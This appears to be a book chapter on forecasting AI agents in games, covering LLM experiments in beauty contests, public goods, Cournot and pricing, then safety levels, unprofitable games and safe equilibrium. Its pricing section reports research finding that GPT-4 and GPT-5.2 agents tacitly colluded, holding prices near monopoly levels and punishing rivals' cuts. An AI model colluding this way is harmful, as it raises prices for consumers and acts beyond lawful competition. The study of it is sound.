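People who play against language models have to predict what the models will do. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) reports an April 2024 experiment in which 72 students played a three-player number-guessing contest for £3, first against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. The students guessed 29 on average against people and 23 against the models, and the share who chose 0 rose from 4 to 15 per cent.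 Of the 11 who chose 0 against the models, six explained that the models would be able to reason their way to 0, and four expected the models to cooperate by choosing 0 so that everyone could share the prize.

The students were wrong about these models. Barak and Costa-Gomes had asked GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 once each, and both answered 50. The mistake was harmless because there were only three players, and any lower guess, including 0, beats two guesses of 50. A player who chose 0 against 17 guesses of 50 would lose, because the target would be about 31, which is closer to 50 than to 0.

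The evidence that people treat models differently is only suggestive. Every student played against people before playing against models, so some may have guessed lower against models simply because they had thought about the game for longer. In one of the four sessions, the three-player game against people was the first task. Without that session, the difference in average guesses shrinks to 4 and is no longer statistically significant, although the rise in guesses of 0 is still marginally significant. Both models are also long out of date. Still, the experiment shows how an equilibrium forecast can fail when players expect equilibrium play from opponents who do not play that way.

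### Contributing to a common pot

In the beauty contest, most models played closer to equilibrium than people did, but they have often played further from it in games where individual and common interests conflict. Teo also had the Qwen models play a public goods game in groups of four. In each of ten rounds, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to put in a common pot, and each token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group. Contributing a token therefore cost the player 0.6 tokens but gained the group 0.6 overall. Contributing nothing is the dominant strategy in a single round, and backward induction gives the same result for all ten. Nobody has a reason to contribute in the last round, so nobody can be rewarded there for contributing in the ninth, and so on back to the first.

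In an earlier study, people in St Gallen who played this game began by contributing about half their tokens, then cut their contributions by 0.91 tokens a round. Teo tried 360 combinations of model size, temperature, numerical precision, training and framing. At every model size, contributions rose by an average of 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round. The largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it had one, as the theory of repeated games suggests. But even when the prompt identified the last round, this model kept contributing as before at all but one temperature.

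Teo concludes that the models retrieve a style of play that suits the type of game and stick to it, without working out the right move for their position in the game. The experiment supports this description of their behavior, but it did not examine what happens inside the models, and small models from one family are a narrow basis for a general claim. Teo notes that in Affonso's benchmark of 25 models from several companies, the models did stop cooperating in the last round of a finite game. Their overall rates of cooperation differed by a factor of 48, so a forecaster would need to know which model was playing.

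In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), Teo proposes that people depart from game theory's standard solutions because their capacity to reason is limited, while language models have read the solutions to well-known games and can reproduce them. If so, models should follow the standard solutions in textbook games and have more trouble with unfamiliar ones. The low guesses in the beauty contest fit this explanation, but some results in Teo's own survey of 15 earlier studies fit it less well. In one study, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65 per cent of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37 per cent for people, even though the game's solution, to defect, is among the best known in game theory. Later studies in the survey found that some stronger models played closer to equilibrium, so the explanation may suit recent models better than GPT-3.5.

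### Prompts that look one round or many rounds ahead

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) shows how much agents' play depends on the horizon set in the prompt. The agents ran on Gemini Pro in separate sessions, so they could affect each other only through their moves. In one game, two agents bid for shares of a resource worth 2 in total to either of them. Each agent's share is its bid divided by the sum of the bids, and it pays its full bid regardless of its share. If the bids are x and y, the first agent's payoff is 2x/(x + y) − x.

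In equilibrium, both agents bid 0.5. Each gets half the resource, and that half is worth 1, so each has a net payoff of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, they still get half each, but their net payoffs rise to 0.9. Bids of 0.1 are not an equilibrium of a single round, because either agent could earn about 1.21 by raising its bid to about 0.35.

Agents prompted to maximise their payoff in the current round and ignore the future gave best responses and settled on the equilibrium. Those prompted to maximise their total payoff over many rounds recognised that the game was repeated but changed their actions slowly, and the outcome depended on where they started. A third prompt, covering ten rounds, explained that everyone would gain if all the bids fell together, suggested a low bid as a signal, and advised matching a cooperative opponent and punishing one who took advantage. In the three runs that Yao and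 colleagues show with this prompt, the agents moved away from the equilibrium and eventually reached the outcome with the highest total payoff.

The result shows that two agents with the same instructions can follow them without communicating, much as Kang's agents did once their prompts described the cooperative strategies. It does not show that the model would discover cooperation unaided, because the third prompt contains most of the strategy. An agent with the third prompt would be bidding low against a best-responder if its opponent had only the first prompt.

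Yao and colleagues followed the agents' moves more closely in a Cournot game, where firms choose how much to produce and each unit earns less as total output rises. Each agent's payoff was 15x − x(x + y), where x is its own quantity and y the other's. In equilibrium both choose 5 and each earns 25, but if both choose 3.75, each earns about 28.1. In one run both began at 5, one cut its quantity to 4, the other followed, and both reached 3.75 by the fifth round. When the researchers made an opponent jump to 5.625, the agent responded with 5, then returned to 3.75 once the opponent had cut back sharply. Cooperation broke down near the end. One agent raised its quantity to 4.5 in the ninth round, and in the last round an agent moved to 5.25, the best response to 4.5.

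Unlike Teo's small models, Gemini took account of the last round. It still did not follow backward induction, which calls for the equilibrium quantity from the first round on, so an equilibrium prediction would have been wrong for most of the game and roughly right at the end.

When there were more than two agents, they cooperated if they could observe each other's actions but behaved erratically if they saw only the total. In a Cournot game, the other agents' actions affect an agent's payoff only through the total, so standard theory gives no reason for this difference in a single round. Yao and colleagues think the agents cared about fairness, which they could not judge from a total. When one agent had much more to gain from the market than the other, both reverted to playing best responses.

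### Prices above the one-shot equilibrium

The best-documented departure from a one-shot equilibrium is in pricing. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. After each period, each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit, and could leave notes for itself. The researchers prompted each agent to maximise long-run profit, but did not mention collusion, describe how demand worked or reveal that the competitor was a program.

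The researchers compared two prompts, with 21 runs of each. The first repeated that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability. The second encouraged risky experiments and pointed out that a firm that charges less than its competitor usually sells more. If each firm chose its price for a single period, the equilibrium price would be 1.47 and each firm would earn 22.3. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92 and earn 33.8 from each. Under the second prompt, the agents charged 1.69 on average in the last 50 periods and earned 28.6 each. Under the first prompt, prices were even higher and profits were close to the monopoly level.

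These experiments used a model from 2023, but Fish and colleagues retested the first prompt in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort. Over 21 runs, the average price was 1.79 and the average profit was 27.2, so much stronger reasoning had not brought prices down to the one-shot equilibrium. Follow-up work by the same group also found the tendency, to varying degrees, in Claude and Gemini models.

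The agents' written plans help explain why. Only 239 of the roughly 88,000 sentences in them mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether these remarks mattered, Fish and colleagues went back to early points in finished runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose again. The agent then set substantially higher prices. Agents in the study also tended to respond to a competitor's price cut with cuts of their own, which faded over several periods, and to reward price increases in the same way.

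Such rewards and punishments can make high prices an equilibrium of the repeated game. Under the experiment's demand formula, a firm whose competitor charges the monopoly price earns the most in that period by undercutting it at about 1.66. This earns about 41, which is 7 or 8 more than the monopoly profit. But if the competitor responds by charging the one-shot equilibrium price from then on, the firm's profit is more than 11 below the monopoly profit in every later period, so only a firm that cared little about the future would undercut.

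The results therefore contradict the single-period forecast, but not equilibrium theory as a whole. High prices, low prices and many prices in between can occur in equilibrium in the repeated game, so the theory allows too many outcomes to predict which one will occur. The payoffs were the same under both prompts, so an observer could not have used them to predict which prompt would lead to higher prices. High prices also do not prove that the agents had reached an equilibrium. That would require showing that neither firm could have earned more by setting its prices differently.

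In another test, an agent with the first prompt faced one with the second, and the agent with the second prompt charged less and earned more. Seemingly sensible changes to the prompt can also fail to move prices. In 12 runs, Fish and colleagues added a statement to the second prompt that early profit is better than late profit. An impatient agent should fear punishment less and so charge less, but the average price stayed at 1.69, and the agents wrote about price wars more often than before.

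The same sensitivity appeared in auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. Two GPT-4 agents valued the item equally, so in the one-shot equilibrium both bid its full value and make no profit. Agents reminded that higher bids win more often roughly matched this prediction over 12 runs. When agents were instead reminded that lower bids cost less, they often bid well below the item's value, and each made an average profit of 11.5 per cent of that value.

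### Equilibrium as a yardstick

In all these experiments, equilibrium was a useful benchmark even where it failed to predict play. Researchers needed the one-shot equilibrium price to tell that GPT-5.2 was charging too much, and Yao and colleagues needed the equilibrium bids to measure how far their agents cooperated. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* uses equilibrium in the same way to study roles, and finds that the identity a prompt assigns to an agent can outweigh the payoffs, in which case the payoff matrix alone does not explain the agent's choices.

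A designer may also need less accuracy from equilibrium predictions than a forecaster does. The model of social media accounts in *LLM Active Alignment* can show that a platform's ranking rules give every account a reason to ignore some group, even if no account responds to those rules perfectly. The experiments suggest checking such a model before relying on it, by running the agents under the old and new rules and seeing whether their behaviour moves in the predicted direction. In the pricing experiment, the added sentence about early profit would have failed this check.

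### Estimating the game from simulations

Another way to use equilibrium is to begin with the strategies that agents actually use. The computer scientist Michael Wellman and colleagues developed this approach, empirical game-theoretic analysis, for situations too complex to describe in a payoff matrix from the outset. It works as follows:

1. The analyst lists some complete strategies, such as trading programs, trained models or prompts.
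2. A simulator plays combinations of these strategies against each other many times, and the analyst records the average payoffs.
3. The averages form the payoff matrix of a new, much smaller game, in which choosing an action means choosing one of the listed strategies. The analyst finds its equilibria.
4. The analyst searches for an unlisted strategy that would earn more against an equilibrium, for example by training an agent to exploit it. If there is one, it joins the list and the process starts again.

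For example, suppose each firm chooses one of the two pricing prompts once and leaves the agent to set prices. The matrix below calls the first prompt "profit" and the second "sales". Only the 28.6 comes from the experiments. The other numbers are invented to fit the pattern that Fish and colleagues report.

| | Firm 2: profit prompt | Firm 2: sales prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1: profit prompt | 32, 32 | 26, 35 |
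| Firm 1: sales prompt | 35, 26 | 28.6, 28.6 |

With these numbers, the choice of prompt is a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm earns more with the sales prompt whatever the other firm does, so the only equilibrium is for both to use it. The predicted profit is 28.6 for each firm, which is less than they could have earned but well above the 22.3 of the one-shot price equilibrium. An analysis of single prices would have missed this because it assumes that firms choose prices, when they actually choose the agents that set them.

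Such a forecast depends on accurate payoff estimates. If the sales prompt earned 31 against the profit prompt instead of 35, neither firm would gain by switching away from a pair of profit prompts, and the game would have two equilibria instead of one. The analyst needs enough simulations to tell 31 from 35, and the number needed rises quickly with the size of the game. Ten interchangeable players choosing among five strategies can form 1,001 combinations. The estimates may also become outdated whenever a developer updates a model.

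Another weakness is that the result depends on which strategies the analyst lists. Suppose the analyst of a three-player beauty contest lists only guesses of 50, 33 and 22. The lowest guess wins in every combination, so everyone guessing 22 is an equilibrium. Adding 15 to the list moves the equilibrium to 15, and the search in step 4 would continue towards 0. The short list would have given a better forecast for Nagel's students. A longer list brings the analysis closer to the equilibrium of the full game, but not necessarily closer to what the players will do. To forecast behaviour, the analyst needs evidence about which strategies the players would consider and how readily they would switch.

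## The payoff an agent can secure whatever the others do

A designer whose agent must act now may have no evidence about which strategies the other agents will consider. The designer can still consider the agent's safety level, which is the highest payoff it can secure whatever the others do. Many game theorists think this is too pessimistic a target outside zero-sum games, because a player who aims for it treats everyone else as an enemy. But Tennenholtz found that in several standard problems from computer science, the safety level equals or comes close to the equilibrium payoff.

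Tennenholtz's method, competitive safety analysis, compares the payoff that a strategy guarantees an agent with the payoff the agent would get in equilibrium. This measures how much the agent loses by refusing to rely on the others. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou had earlier compared equilibrium with the best outcome a central controller could arrange, to measure how much a whole system loses through selfish behaviour.

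### Two users and two lines

In the simplest case, the congestion game, two users each pick a line, and sharing a line halves its value. Suppose a user who has a line alone now gets 1 from the fast line and 0.8 from the slow one.

The same method as before gives a mixed equilibrium in which both users take the fast line with probability 2/3 and each has an expected payoff of 0.667. An agent that wants the highest guaranteed payoff should instead take the fast line with probability 4/9. The table compares this strategy with the alternatives.

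| The agent's strategy | Other user on fast line | Other user on slow line | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always slow | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Fast with probability 2/3 (mixed equilibrium) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Fast with probability 4/9 (safety level) | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The safety-level strategy guarantees a payoff that the equilibrium strategy earns only if the other user also plays the equilibrium strategy. This holds for any slow-line value α between 1/2 and 1. The equilibrium probability of taking the fast line is (2 − α)/(1 + α), the safety-level probability is α/(1 + α), and the expected payoff is 3α/(2 + 2α) either way.

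However, the mixed equilibrium is the worst one for both users, because it pays each of them exactly their safety level, and a player gets at least its safety level in every equilibrium. The game also has two equilibria in which the users take different lines, where the user on the fast line gets 1 and the other gets 0.8. If the users could arrange to take turns on the fast line, they would average 0.9 each.

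The guarantee also applies only to the average payoff, so any single message may still share the slow line and earn 0.4. It holds only if the other user cannot predict the agent's random choices. If the other user could predict them, for instance by knowing the seed of the agent's random number generator, the agent could guarantee only the 0.5 it gets by always taking the fast line.

### When the safety level equals an equilibrium payoff

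Tennenholtz proved that the match between the two payoffs extends to a large class of games with two players and two actions each. A player's safety level equals its expected payoff in an equilibrium of the game if the game is generic, neither player has a dominant action, and the player's safety-level strategy is mixed. A game is generic if a player's two actions always earn it different payoffs against any given action by the other player.

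For the proof, write player 1's payoffs as follows:

| | Player 2: left | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: top | a | b |
| Player 1: bottom | c | d |

1. Since neither of player 1's actions is dominant, top is better against one column and bottom against the other. So a − c and d − b have the same sign. Let D = (a − c) + (d − b), which is not zero.
2. If player 2 picks left with probability q = (d − b)/D, player 1 is indifferent between its actions. By step 1, q lies strictly between 0 and 1. The same argument gives a probability for player 1 that leaves player 2 indifferent, so the game has a mixed equilibrium. Player 1's expected payoff in it is qa + (1 − q)b = (ad − bc)/D.
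3. Now let player 1 pick top with probability p. Its payoff against each column is a straight line in p, and neither line is flat because the game is generic. If the lower of the two lines is highest at some p strictly between 0 and 1, the lines must cross there. Setting pa + (1 − p)c equal to pb + (1 − p)d gives p = (d − c)/D.
4. The payoff at that point is pa + (1 − p)c = (ad − bc)/D, the same as in step 2.

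In a mixed equilibrium, player 2 chooses its probabilities so that player 1 can't gain by favouring either action. If player 2 only wanted to keep player 1's payoff down, it would choose the same probabilities. This is why player 1 earns no more in this equilibrium against a self-interested opponent than it would against a hostile one.

The third condition matters. Tennenholtz gives this counterexample:

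| | Player 2: left | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: top | 100, 100 | 40, 210 |
| Player 1: bottom | 60, 200 | 50, 90 |

In the only equilibrium, player 2 picks left with probability 0.2, player 1 picks top half the time, and player 1's expected payoff is 52. If player 1 picks top with probability p, it earns 60 + 40p against left and 50 − 10p against right. The payoff against right is always lower, and it is highest at p = 0, so player 1 gets its best guarantee, 50, by always picking bottom. No strategy guarantees 52, and the equilibrium strategy earns only 45 if player 2 always picks right.

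Tennenholtz also proved a version for two-player games with any number of actions, provided that the payoffs depend only on which two actions the players choose and not on who chooses which. Voting games such as the leadership vote meet this condition. If such a game has an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions, each player can secure its equilibrium payoff by copying the other's equilibrium probabilities. Pruzhansky (2013) reports in *Maximin play in completely mixed strategic games* that, under fairly general conditions, maximin strategies can guarantee the equilibrium payoff in games whose equilibrium uses every action.

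### Many users on the same network

With many users, the safety level is usually somewhat below the equilibrium payoff, so Tennenholtz measured the ratio between them. In a series of games of the same kind with more and more players, a strategy is a C-competitive safety strategy if the agent's lowest equilibrium payoff, divided by the payoff the strategy guarantees, approaches a limit of at most C. If C is 2, for example, the agent can be sure of at least about half its lowest equilibrium payoff in a large game.

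Suppose n users share the two lines. If k users are on a line, each gets 1/k on the fast line and α/k on the slow one. In equilibrium both lines are about equally good, so about 1/(1 + α) of the users take the fast line and each user gets about (1 + α)/n. With α = 0.8 and 90 users, 50 take the fast line, 40 take the slow one, and everyone gets 0.02.

The cautious agent again takes the fast line with probability α/(1 + α) and the slow line with probability 1/(1 + α). Multiplying each probability by the value of its line gives α/(1 + α) both times. If f users end up on the fast line and s on the slow one, counting the agent itself on whichever line it is considering, the agent expects

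α/(1 + α) × (1/f + 1/s).

The others do the most damage by splitting evenly, because any crowding on one line leaves more room on the other. In a large game, f and s are then both about n/2, and the agent expects 4α/((1 + α)n). Dividing the equilibrium payoff by this guarantee gives

(1 + α)²/(4α).

The ratio falls as α rises towards 1. If the slow line is at least half as good as the fast one, the ratio is largest at α = 1/2, where it is 2.25/2 = 9/8, so the agent can secure at least 8/9 of its equilibrium payoff. With α = 0.8, the ratio is only 1.0125 in the limit, and with 90 users the agent can secure about 0.0195, compared with 0.02 in equilibrium. An agent that took the fast line, as 50 users do in equilibrium, would get only 1/90, or about 0.011, if everyone else took it too.

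When the slow line is very slow, the formula gives a poor guarantee, but the agent can always take the fast line instead and get at least 1/n, which makes the ratio 1 + α. Both strategies have a ratio of 4/3 at α = 1/3. By choosing the better one, the agent keeps the ratio at 4/3 or less for two lines of any speed.

The result extends to any number of lines. Tennenholtz's ratio simplifies to the lines' average speed multiplied by the average of one divided by each speed. For three lines with speeds 1, 0.8 and 0.5, it is 0.767 × 1.417, or about 1.09. The ratio never exceeds the average speed divided by the slowest speed. If every line is at least half as fast as the fastest, the ratio is therefore at most 2, and the agent can secure at least half its equilibrium payoff however many lines there are.

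The guarantee is weaker in a first-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Suppose each of n bidders has a private value for the item, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, a bidder with value v bids (1 − 1/n)v. It wins if all the others have lower values, which happens with probability vⁿ⁻¹, and it then earns v/n, so its expected profit is vⁿ/n.

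At worst, the others bid their full values. The bidder then wins only if all their values are below (1 − 1/n)v, which has probability ((1 − 1/n)v)ⁿ⁻¹. The bidder's guaranteed profit is therefore ((n − 1)/n)ⁿ⁻¹ of the equilibrium profit. This fraction is 1/2 with two bidders and about 0.39 with ten, and it falls towards 1/e, or about 0.37, as the number of bidders grows. The equilibrium bid is therefore an e-competitive safety strategy. It is also the safety-level strategy, even though the auction is not zero-sum.

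This guarantee holds against a narrower range of behaviour than the guarantee for the communication lines. Tennenholtz assumes that nobody bids above their value and that the agent knows how the values are distributed. A faulty program that always bid 1 would leave the agent with no profit.

### Unprofitable games

In some games, safe play secures both players everything that equilibrium offers them. John Harsanyi called these games unprofitable. Ismail gives an example equivalent to one that Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler discussed in 1972:

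| | Player 2: left | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: top | 5, 1 | 1, 5 |
| Player 1: bottom | 1, 13 | 5, 1 |

In the only equilibrium, player 1 picks top with probability 3/4 and player 2 picks left with probability 1/2, which gives them expected payoffs of 3 and 4. Each player can guarantee the same expected payoff, whatever the other does, if player 1 picks top with probability 1/2 and player 2 picks left with probability 1/4. The equilibrium strategies are riskier, because player 1 would average only 2 if player 2 always picked right, and player 2 would average only 3 if player 1 always picked top.

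Harsanyi argued in 1966 that players should use their maximin strategies in such games. According to Ismail, Aumann and Maschler wrote in *Some thoughts on the minimax principle* (1972) that they did not know what to recommend, but that maximin strategies seemed preferable. By 1985, Aumann found it "hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies" (quoted in Hargreaves Heap and Seven).

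The main objection is that mutual safe play is unstable. If player 1 expects player 2 to play safe, and so to pick right three times out of four, it can earn 4 instead of 3 by picking bottom. If player 2 expects player 1 to play safe, it can earn 7 instead of 4 by picking left. So an adviser who told both players to play safe could not count on either to do it.

But a player who acts on this reasoning gives up its guarantee. If both players do so, the outcome is bottom and left, and player 1 gets a payoff of only 1. Equilibrium is not much more secure, because neither player has a positive reason to mix in the required proportions. In *Learning in unprofitable games*, Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer (2025) studied how play evolves in a class of unprofitable games with three actions each. Neither the pure equilibrium nor the pure maximin strategy was a stable resting point under the learning processes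 they examined. Play moved toward the mixed equilibrium in some cases, moved away from it in others, and sometimes circled around it.

The objection is strong against a forecast that both players will play safe, or advice that both should, but weaker against a designer who instructs only one agent. That agent gets its 3 whether or not player 2 also plays safe, so the designer does not need mutual safe play to be stable. The designer would need some grounds for predicting player 2 to hope for more than 3.

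### What people do in unprofitable games

Morgan and Sefton (2002), in *An experimental investigation of unprofitable games*, tested whether people play equilibrium or maximin strategies in two such games. Neither strategy accounted for more than 53 per cent of choices in either game, which supports the doubts about equilibrium but does not show that people play maximin instead. Participants did not settle on one or the other as they gained experience. How well each theory predicted their choices depended on how risky the equilibrium strategy was, which differed between the two games.

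In another experiment, *Mixed strategies in an unprofitable game*, participants could state the exact probability with which they wanted to play each of two actions. This removes one possible explanation for the earlier results, that people want to randomise but do it badly. Their choices were still far from both Nash equilibrium and maximin. Quantal response equilibrium, which allows for mistakes, predicted their average choices well.

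Shachat, Swarthout and Wei (2011), in *Man versus Nash*, looked at what people do when their opponent really does play the equilibrium strategy. In one of their two games, each player could gamble or play safe:

| | Column player: gamble | Column player: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Row player: gamble | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row player: safe | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

In equilibrium, both players gamble half the time and have an expected payoff of 1, the same amount the safe action guarantees. Thirty students played 200 rounds, half in each role. They played each other for the first 23 rounds. Then, without telling them, the researchers replaced each student's opponent with a program that chose each action half the time.

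Over the last 100 rounds, the row players gambled 46 per cent of the time and the column players 28 per cent, but individuals varied widely. Of the 15 row players, six gambled significantly less than half the time and five significantly more. Ten of the 15 column players gambled significantly less than half the time, but only one played safe in every round.

To allow for changes over time, Shachat and colleagues also fitted a model in which players switch between always gambling, always playing safe and mixing equally. In the long run, row players in the model mix equally 90 per cent of the time. Column players mix equally 53 per cent of the time and play safe 41 per cent. The column estimate is less reliable because, when the researchers estimated the three strategies from the data, they did not match the assumed ones.

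Against a program that mixes equally, both actions earn 1 on average, so the students lost nothing by favouring either. The experiment shows that an equilibrium opponent does little to keep people at equilibrium, and that some people favour the safer action when doing so doesn't lower their average payoff. It can't show whether caution would have protected them, because the program never deviated from equal mixing. Tennenholtz recommended a strategy for software and did not claim that people would play safe, so none of these experiments contradicts him.

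### When two cautious players do better than equilibrium

A safety level is a minimum, and two cautious players may earn more than that when they meet. Hargreaves Heap and Seven asked whether they can even earn more than in equilibrium. In one of their examples, both players choose x, y or z, and the game is symmetric. These are the payoffs to a player:

| | Other: x | Other: y | Other: z |
|---|---|---|---|
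| x | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| y | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| z | 8 | 4 | 3 |

In the only equilibrium, each player chooses x half the time and y and z a quarter of the time each, and expects 5.75. The safety-level strategy is to choose y with probability 5/8 and z with probability 3/8. It earns 5.5 against x or z and 6.5 against y. If two cautious players both use it, each faces y with probability 5/8 and so expects 6.125, which is more than in equilibrium.

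If a cautious player meets someone who uses the equilibrium strategy, the cautious player expects 5.75 and the other expects 5.625. In a population with only these two types, cautious players would therefore do better on average if opponents were matched at random. But this comparison leaves out other strategies. A player who always chose y would earn 7.625 against a cautious opponent, so mutual caution is again unstable. The cautious player's payoff would also rise, to 6.5.

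Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that mutual safe play never gives both players more than every equilibrium does when each player has two actions. It can do so once both have at least two actions and one has at least three. In many games where this happens, it survives any sufficiently small change to the payoffs. The opposite ranking, in which an equilibrium gives both players more than mutual safe play, survives small changes too. Hargreaves Heap and Seven conclude that neither safe play nor equilibrium play is better in general. They also show that there are equally many games of each kind, but both sets are infinite, so this doesn't show how often an agent would meet either kind in practice.

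The ranking can change even when the players' incentives do not. Adding an amount that depends only on the other player's action to a player's payoffs doesn't change that player's best responses. The equilibria therefore stay the same, but the safety level can change. In the game above, suppose we multiply all payoffs by 4, then add 14 whenever the other player chooses x and subtract 4 whenever the other chooses y. The equilibrium strategies are unchanged, but the equilibrium payoff is now 29 and the payoff from mutual safe play is 28. A designer who knows only each player's best responses therefore can't tell whether playing safe would sacrifice much payoff.

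Playing cautiously can also do better than aiming for an equilibrium when a game has several equilibria and the players fail to coordinate on one. In another of their examples, each player can guarantee a payoff of 2. One equilibrium gives the first player 4 and the second player 2, and the other gives them 3 and 5, but both get nothing if they aim for different equilibria. If each player independently aims for either equilibrium with equal probability, they average 1.75 each, less than the 2 they could have guaranteed.

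### What caution costs

In the stag hunt, the safety-level strategy is to hunt hare, which earns 8 if the partner hunts stag and 7 if the partner hunts hare. Two cautious hunters therefore get 7 each, when they could have had 9 each by hunting stag. A hunter who is 99 per cent sure that the partner will hunt stag expects 8.91 from stag and 7.99 from hare, so hunting hare lowers the expected payoff by 0.92.

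A player can give up much more by playing safe. If a stag caught together were worth 900 to each hunter instead of 9, hare would still be the safety-level strategy, because a lone stag hunter would still get nothing. Yet a hunter who thought the partner had a 1 per cent chance of hunting stag would expect 9 from stag and about 7 from hare. The safety level leaves out how much a player could gain if the partner hunted stag, just as an equilibrium check leaves out how much the player could lose if the partner didn't.

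Ismail shows that adding one pointless action for each player can sharply lower the safety level. In the unprofitable game where player 1 can secure 3 and player 2 can secure 4, suppose each player gets a third action called "trick". A player who chooses trick gets 0. The other player gets 0 if it also chose trick and otherwise loses a tiny amount, such as 0.01. The old equilibrium survives, because a player who switched to trick would get 0 instead of 3 or 4. But the old strategies no longer guarantee anything above −0.01, so the only safety-level strategy is now trick, which guarantees 0. A strictly cautious player 1 would therefore give up an expected payoff of 3 to avoid a possible loss of 0.01, even though player 2 has no reason to inflict that loss.

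The example suggests that a player should ignore threats that would hurt the player who carries them out. Ismail builds this idea into a proposed solution concept, maximin equilibrium. Each player evaluates a proposed agreement on a strategy profile by the lowest payoff it could get if the other player either kept to the agreement or deviated profitably. Player 2 would lose by switching to trick, so player 1 can disregard that possibility. But player 1 must know player 2's payoffs and trust player 2 not to act against its own interests. A safety-level strategy requires neither the knowledge nor the trust, and an agent that faces buggy or badly trained software may not be able to rely on such trust.

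Eilon (1973) points out in *Further thoughts on the minimax principle* that players can often find strategies that yield more than maximin, but only with restraint and cooperation. In the stag hunt, a hunter who takes the risk gets the extra 2 only if the partner takes it too.

### Allowing for some chance of a hostile opponent

Equilibrium assumes that the others will certainly play their parts, and the safety level assumes the worst of them. Ganzfried (2022), in *Safe Equilibrium*, proposes a concept with an adjustable assumption in between. The designer of an agent that faces one opponent picks a probability ε that the opponent will behave in the most harmful way possible. A safe equilibrium then has three parts:

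- With probability ε, the opponent uses a strategy that minimises the agent's payoff.
- With probability 1 − ε, the opponent plays a best response to the agent's strategy.
- The agent plays a best response to this mixture.

At ε = 0 a safe equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, and at ε = 1 the agent plays its safety-level strategy. Ganzfried proves that a safe equilibrium always exists by treating the self-interested and hostile parts of the opponent as separate players and applying Nash's theorem to the larger game. The definition also covers games with more than two players and cases where the opponent suspects the agent of being hostile. The hostile part can also represent an opponent that appears irrational because it assigns different payoffs to the outcomes, has computed an equilibrium only approximately, or is following a different equilibrium.

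In the stag hunt, a hostile partner hunts hare, since that is worse for the agent whichever animal the agent hunts. A self-interested partner hunts stag if the agent does. For an agent that hunts stag, ε therefore acts as the chance that the partner hunts hare, and hunting stag is part of a safe equilibrium as long as ε is at most 1/8. Above that, the agent must hunt hare. Unlike the safety level, this rule depends on the stag's value. If the stag were worth 900, the agent could hunt it as long as ε was no more than about 0.992.

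But hunting hare is also part of a safe equilibrium at every ε, because a self-interested partner who expects the agent to hunt hare will do the same. The concept therefore protects an agent against some hostility but does not identify which equilibrium a self-interested partner expects.

Ganzfried's first example is a version of Chicken. A driver gets 0 if both swerve, −1 for swerving alone, 1 for going straight alone and −10 if they crash. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 0.9. That strategy is still part of a safe equilibrium if ε is at most 0.1. Above that, the agent should always swerve, which is also its safety-level strategy.

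A compromise can also differ from both extremes. In Ganzfried's security game, a defender protects one of three targets and an attacker chooses one to attack. The table gives the probability that the defender protects each target, and the last column gives the defender's lowest expected payoff whichever target is attacked.

| Defender's strategy | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
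| Equilibrium (ε up to 0.314) | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.22 | −3.06 |
| Compromise (ε from 0.314 to 0.569) | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.19 | −1.77 |
| Safety level (ε above 0.569) | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.37 | −0.96 |

The defender's worst-case payoff improves as it allows for more hostility. However, this game gives little reason to compromise, because the defender's expected payoff in equilibrium is −0.96, the same as its safety level. The safety-level strategy earns that amount whichever target the attacker chooses, so the defender could have full protection without giving up any of its equilibrium payoff. A compromise is worth considering in games like the stag hunt, where playing safe means giving up a higher equilibrium payoff. Ganzfried's general description of maximin play as "exceedingly conservative" fits those games better than this one.

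A safe equilibrium is also harder to compute than a safety-level strategy, which linear programming finds efficiently in a two-player game. Ganzfried proves that finding a safe equilibrium is PPAD-hard whenever ε is a fixed number below 1, so it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. In tests on random games, an exact method took about 4 seconds on average for two players with 25 actions each, but nearly 8 minutes for three players with five actions each.

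Above all, the designer has to choose ε. Ganzfried suggests basing it on beliefs about the opponent and knowledge of the setting, with higher values where mistakes could be fatal, as in driving or national security. In the stag hunt, the agent can hunt stag if ε is 0.12 but not if it is 0.13, and an agent that has never met its partner has little basis for choosing between these values.

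## Regret as a measure of an agent's play

An agent that plays the same game many times does not have to decide in advance how hostile the others might be, because it can adjust to what they do. One common measure of how well it adjusts is regret, the gap between what the agent earned and what its best fixed action would have earned against the same play by the others. Over T rounds, player i's regret is

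Rᵢ(T) = max over a of [ Σₜ Uᵢ(a, a₋ᵢᵗ) ] − Σₜ Uᵢ(aᵢᵗ, a₋ᵢᵗ),

where aᵢᵗ is the player's action in round t and a₋ᵢᵗ stands for the others' actions. Dividing by T gives the average regret. For example, the two identical agents that used fictitious play in the congestion game averaged 2.8 each. Either line, chosen every time, would have averaged 3.6 against the same opponent, so each agent had an average regret of 0.8.

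James Hannan proved in 1957 that a player can bring its average regret to zero or below in the long run, whatever the others do. David Blackwell reached the same result through a theorem on when a player whose payoffs are lists of numbers can force their running average into a target region. Here each list holds the regret for each action, and the target region contains the lists with no positive regret. Researchers call a method that achieves this a no-regret algorithm, although the guarantee covers only average regret.

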